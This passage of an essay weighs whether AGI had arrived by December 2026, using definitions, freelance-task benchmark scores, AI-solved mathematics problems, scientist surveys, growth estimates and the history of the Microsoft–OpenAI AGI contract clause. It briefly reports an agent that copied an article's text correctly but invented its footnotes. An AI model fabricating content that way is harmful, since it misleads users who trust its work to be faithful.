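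*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states the problem as a theorem. It measures generality against a chosen distribution of tasks (a set of tasks and how often each comes up) and concludes that a date for AGI has no formal meaning until somebody chooses that distribution. On this account, success on the prompts people type today is evidence only of competence at those prompts. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising test scores can't show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available tests don't cover all of them.

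Brockman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, probably also differ mostly over what "AGI" means, since both have inside knowledge of the most advanced systems. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. In April he listed what was still missing, including continuous learning, better memory and consistent reasoning.

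Cotra suspects that the argument over the word "AGI" hides a bigger disagreement about how far AI will advance. She bets that many people who say AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI absurd. If she is right, some people who say AGI exists expect less progress in the next decade than some who say it doesn't.

### Freelance projects and famous theorems

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that are unusually close to real work. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid people to do remotely, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about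 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

That is a very large rise for 13 months, but the best system still falls short of a typical freelancer. If a second, equally skilled freelancer had done each project, judges would have rated the second version at least as good as the first about half the time or more. Fable 5.2 falls somewhat below that, and Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang had in mind, falls far below it. The comparison may be slightly unfair to AI, since clients had paid for the human work and the worst of it may already have been excluded.

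In the same autumn, AI was solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for generations. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The new rate is at least 68 times the earlier average. At that rate, the other 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months, though they are probably harder.

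Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures contradict some people's suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by stumbling on counterexamples.

How can AI prove the Riemann hypothesis and still botch more than half of a set of freelance jobs? Part of the answer is that one correct proof is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

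$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to get stuck in the same places, but a company can afford many attempts and use a proof-checking program to reject the failures.

A freelancer delivers once, and everything has to be right. If a project has $k$ parts and the AI gets each one right with probability $q$, the chance that the whole project is right is

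$$q^k$$

An AI that gets 96% of the parts right will complete only 44% of 20-part projects without a mistake. No program can identify which of the AI's drafts of a kitchen plan or a product video the client would reject.

In early 2026, a writer at Epoch AI asked an agent to move a finished article into a newsletter. The agent copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. The same article cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen. That would cut five hours to between three and eight minutes, though not for mathematics, which doesn't require using a screen.

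The mathematics count also credits AI with the best result from any system, including unreleased ones. AGI Society makes this point about the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's proposed proof came from an internal model stronger than Astra, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. The freelance index, by contrast, scores one model at a time on the same list of projects.

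After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence if it couldn't drive on its own, since most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is a debatable counterexample, because most definitions of superintelligence leave out physical skills and driverless taxis already carry passengers. The freelance projects are a better counterexample because they are desk work, and a system that matches professionals on 41% of them doesn't far exceed humans at virtually everything.

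The table applies the main ability definitions to the best systems of December 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Met | They already gave chatbots this rating in 2023 |
| AGI according to Chen and colleagues | Met | Fluent conversation and expert results in many fields |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undecidable | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks, and the freelance results suggest AI is close but short |
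| Above the human median in all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Undecidable | Good tests are scarce for four of the ten |
| Full marks on the ten-domain score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | AI still lacks dependable long-term memory |
| OpenAI's definition | Not met | AI doesn't yet outperform people at most remote work, let alone physical work |
| Superintelligence | Not met | Superhuman results cover only some fields |

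Chen and colleagues' verdict is the most open to challenge because their tiers of evidence are easier to satisfy than their definition, which covers "almost all" cognitive tasks. Applying the definition strictly would mean waiting for a much higher freelance score before reaching that verdict.

### Effects on science and the economy

The stages depend on what has changed in the world, and the case for a new stage is strongest in mathematics. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level is a practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain. Mathematicians can't go back to a time when people found nearly all the important proofs, and solving 32 famous problems in half a year is extreme by the field's historical standards. But mathematics is a small field, and most of the world might not notice the change.

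Science as a whole has changed less. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

The backlog is the most revealing figure. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, leaving two untested. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but the laboratory has the same benches and technicians, it leaves twelve untested each month and publishes no more than before. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Karnofsky's PASTA would automate essentially all the human work behind scientific progress, so it wouldn't leave that backlog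 for people to test.

The time saved can also give a rough idea of how far the economy is from explosive growth. Suppose every worker in the world saved seven hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on equally useful work. Output would rise by

$$\frac{40}{33} - 1 \approx 21\%$$

Cotra's threshold for transformative AI is economic growth of 20–30% every year. Giving the whole world the scientists' savings would supply about one year of that growth, because the gain would happen only once. Even this is a very generous assumption, since most people's jobs are much harder to speed up than a scientist's. World output is growing at around 3% a year.

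Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite evidence that AI's economic effects are much smaller than its test scores would suggest. Only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that it will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Both findings date from 2025, before AI could do more than a small fraction of the freelance projects, so they are weak evidence about future productivity. Ball wrote that he would no longer be surprised if national statistics showed faster growth, job losses or both from AI by the end of 2026. Even if he is right, an extra percentage point would raise world growth from 3% to 4%, still far below 20%.

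The middle level, a change as broad as electricity, needs a different test, which is whether most of life depends on the technology. Hospitals and trade can't do without electricity. If all AI models went offline tomorrow, programmers and scientists would lose a great deal and many other people would be inconvenienced, but most hospitals and shops would probably carry on. AI has spread widely, but most of life doesn't yet depend on it. It is impossible to tell from the present figures whether existing models could bring about such a change if they had another 20 years to spread.

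| Stage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change in one field | Met in mathematics | Famous problems are falling at least 68 times as fast as before |
| Change as broad as electricity | Not met | Most essential services could still manage without AI |
| Change as large as the industrial revolution | Not met | World growth is near 3% a year |
| AI research adequacy | Undecidable | No company has let AI carry on alone for long enough to find out |
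| AI research parity | Undecidable, but unlikely | AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, and nobody has measured what it could do alone |
| Adequacy in AI production, or self-sufficient AI | Not met | People still build and repair the chip factories and power grids |

### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, billions of dollars for Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on whether AGI existed. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license Microsoft only "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights were supposed to end once OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to that definition once lawyers had to apply it.

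The companies first replaced the definition with a profit threshold. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to check than the charter's definition, but it measured profitability rather than capability. A chatbot no more capable than today's could reach the threshold by selling enough advertising, and a true AGI might never reach it if competition drove its price down to cost.

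In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI.

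The share was 20%, so OpenAI owed Microsoft $2 billion for every $10 billion of sales, and the payments would have stopped if the panel had agreed that AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to conclude early that it had, and Microsoft an equally strong reason to conclude so late. *Pathways to AGI* observes that such a threshold changes what companies want to say about a system even when the system stays the same, and can reward delay and vagueness. It also notes that the definition became an issue in court, where Musk's case against OpenAI included the claim that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

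The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. Under the current terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider.

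*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. Both companies had a strong incentive to find a workable definition of AGI, but after trying a one-sentence definition, a profit target and a panel of experts, they settled on dates and a cap instead.

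Five months later, Brockman said he thought AGI was here. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and the revenue share would have depended on the panel's decision. By September, such a declaration no longer affected what either company owed the other.
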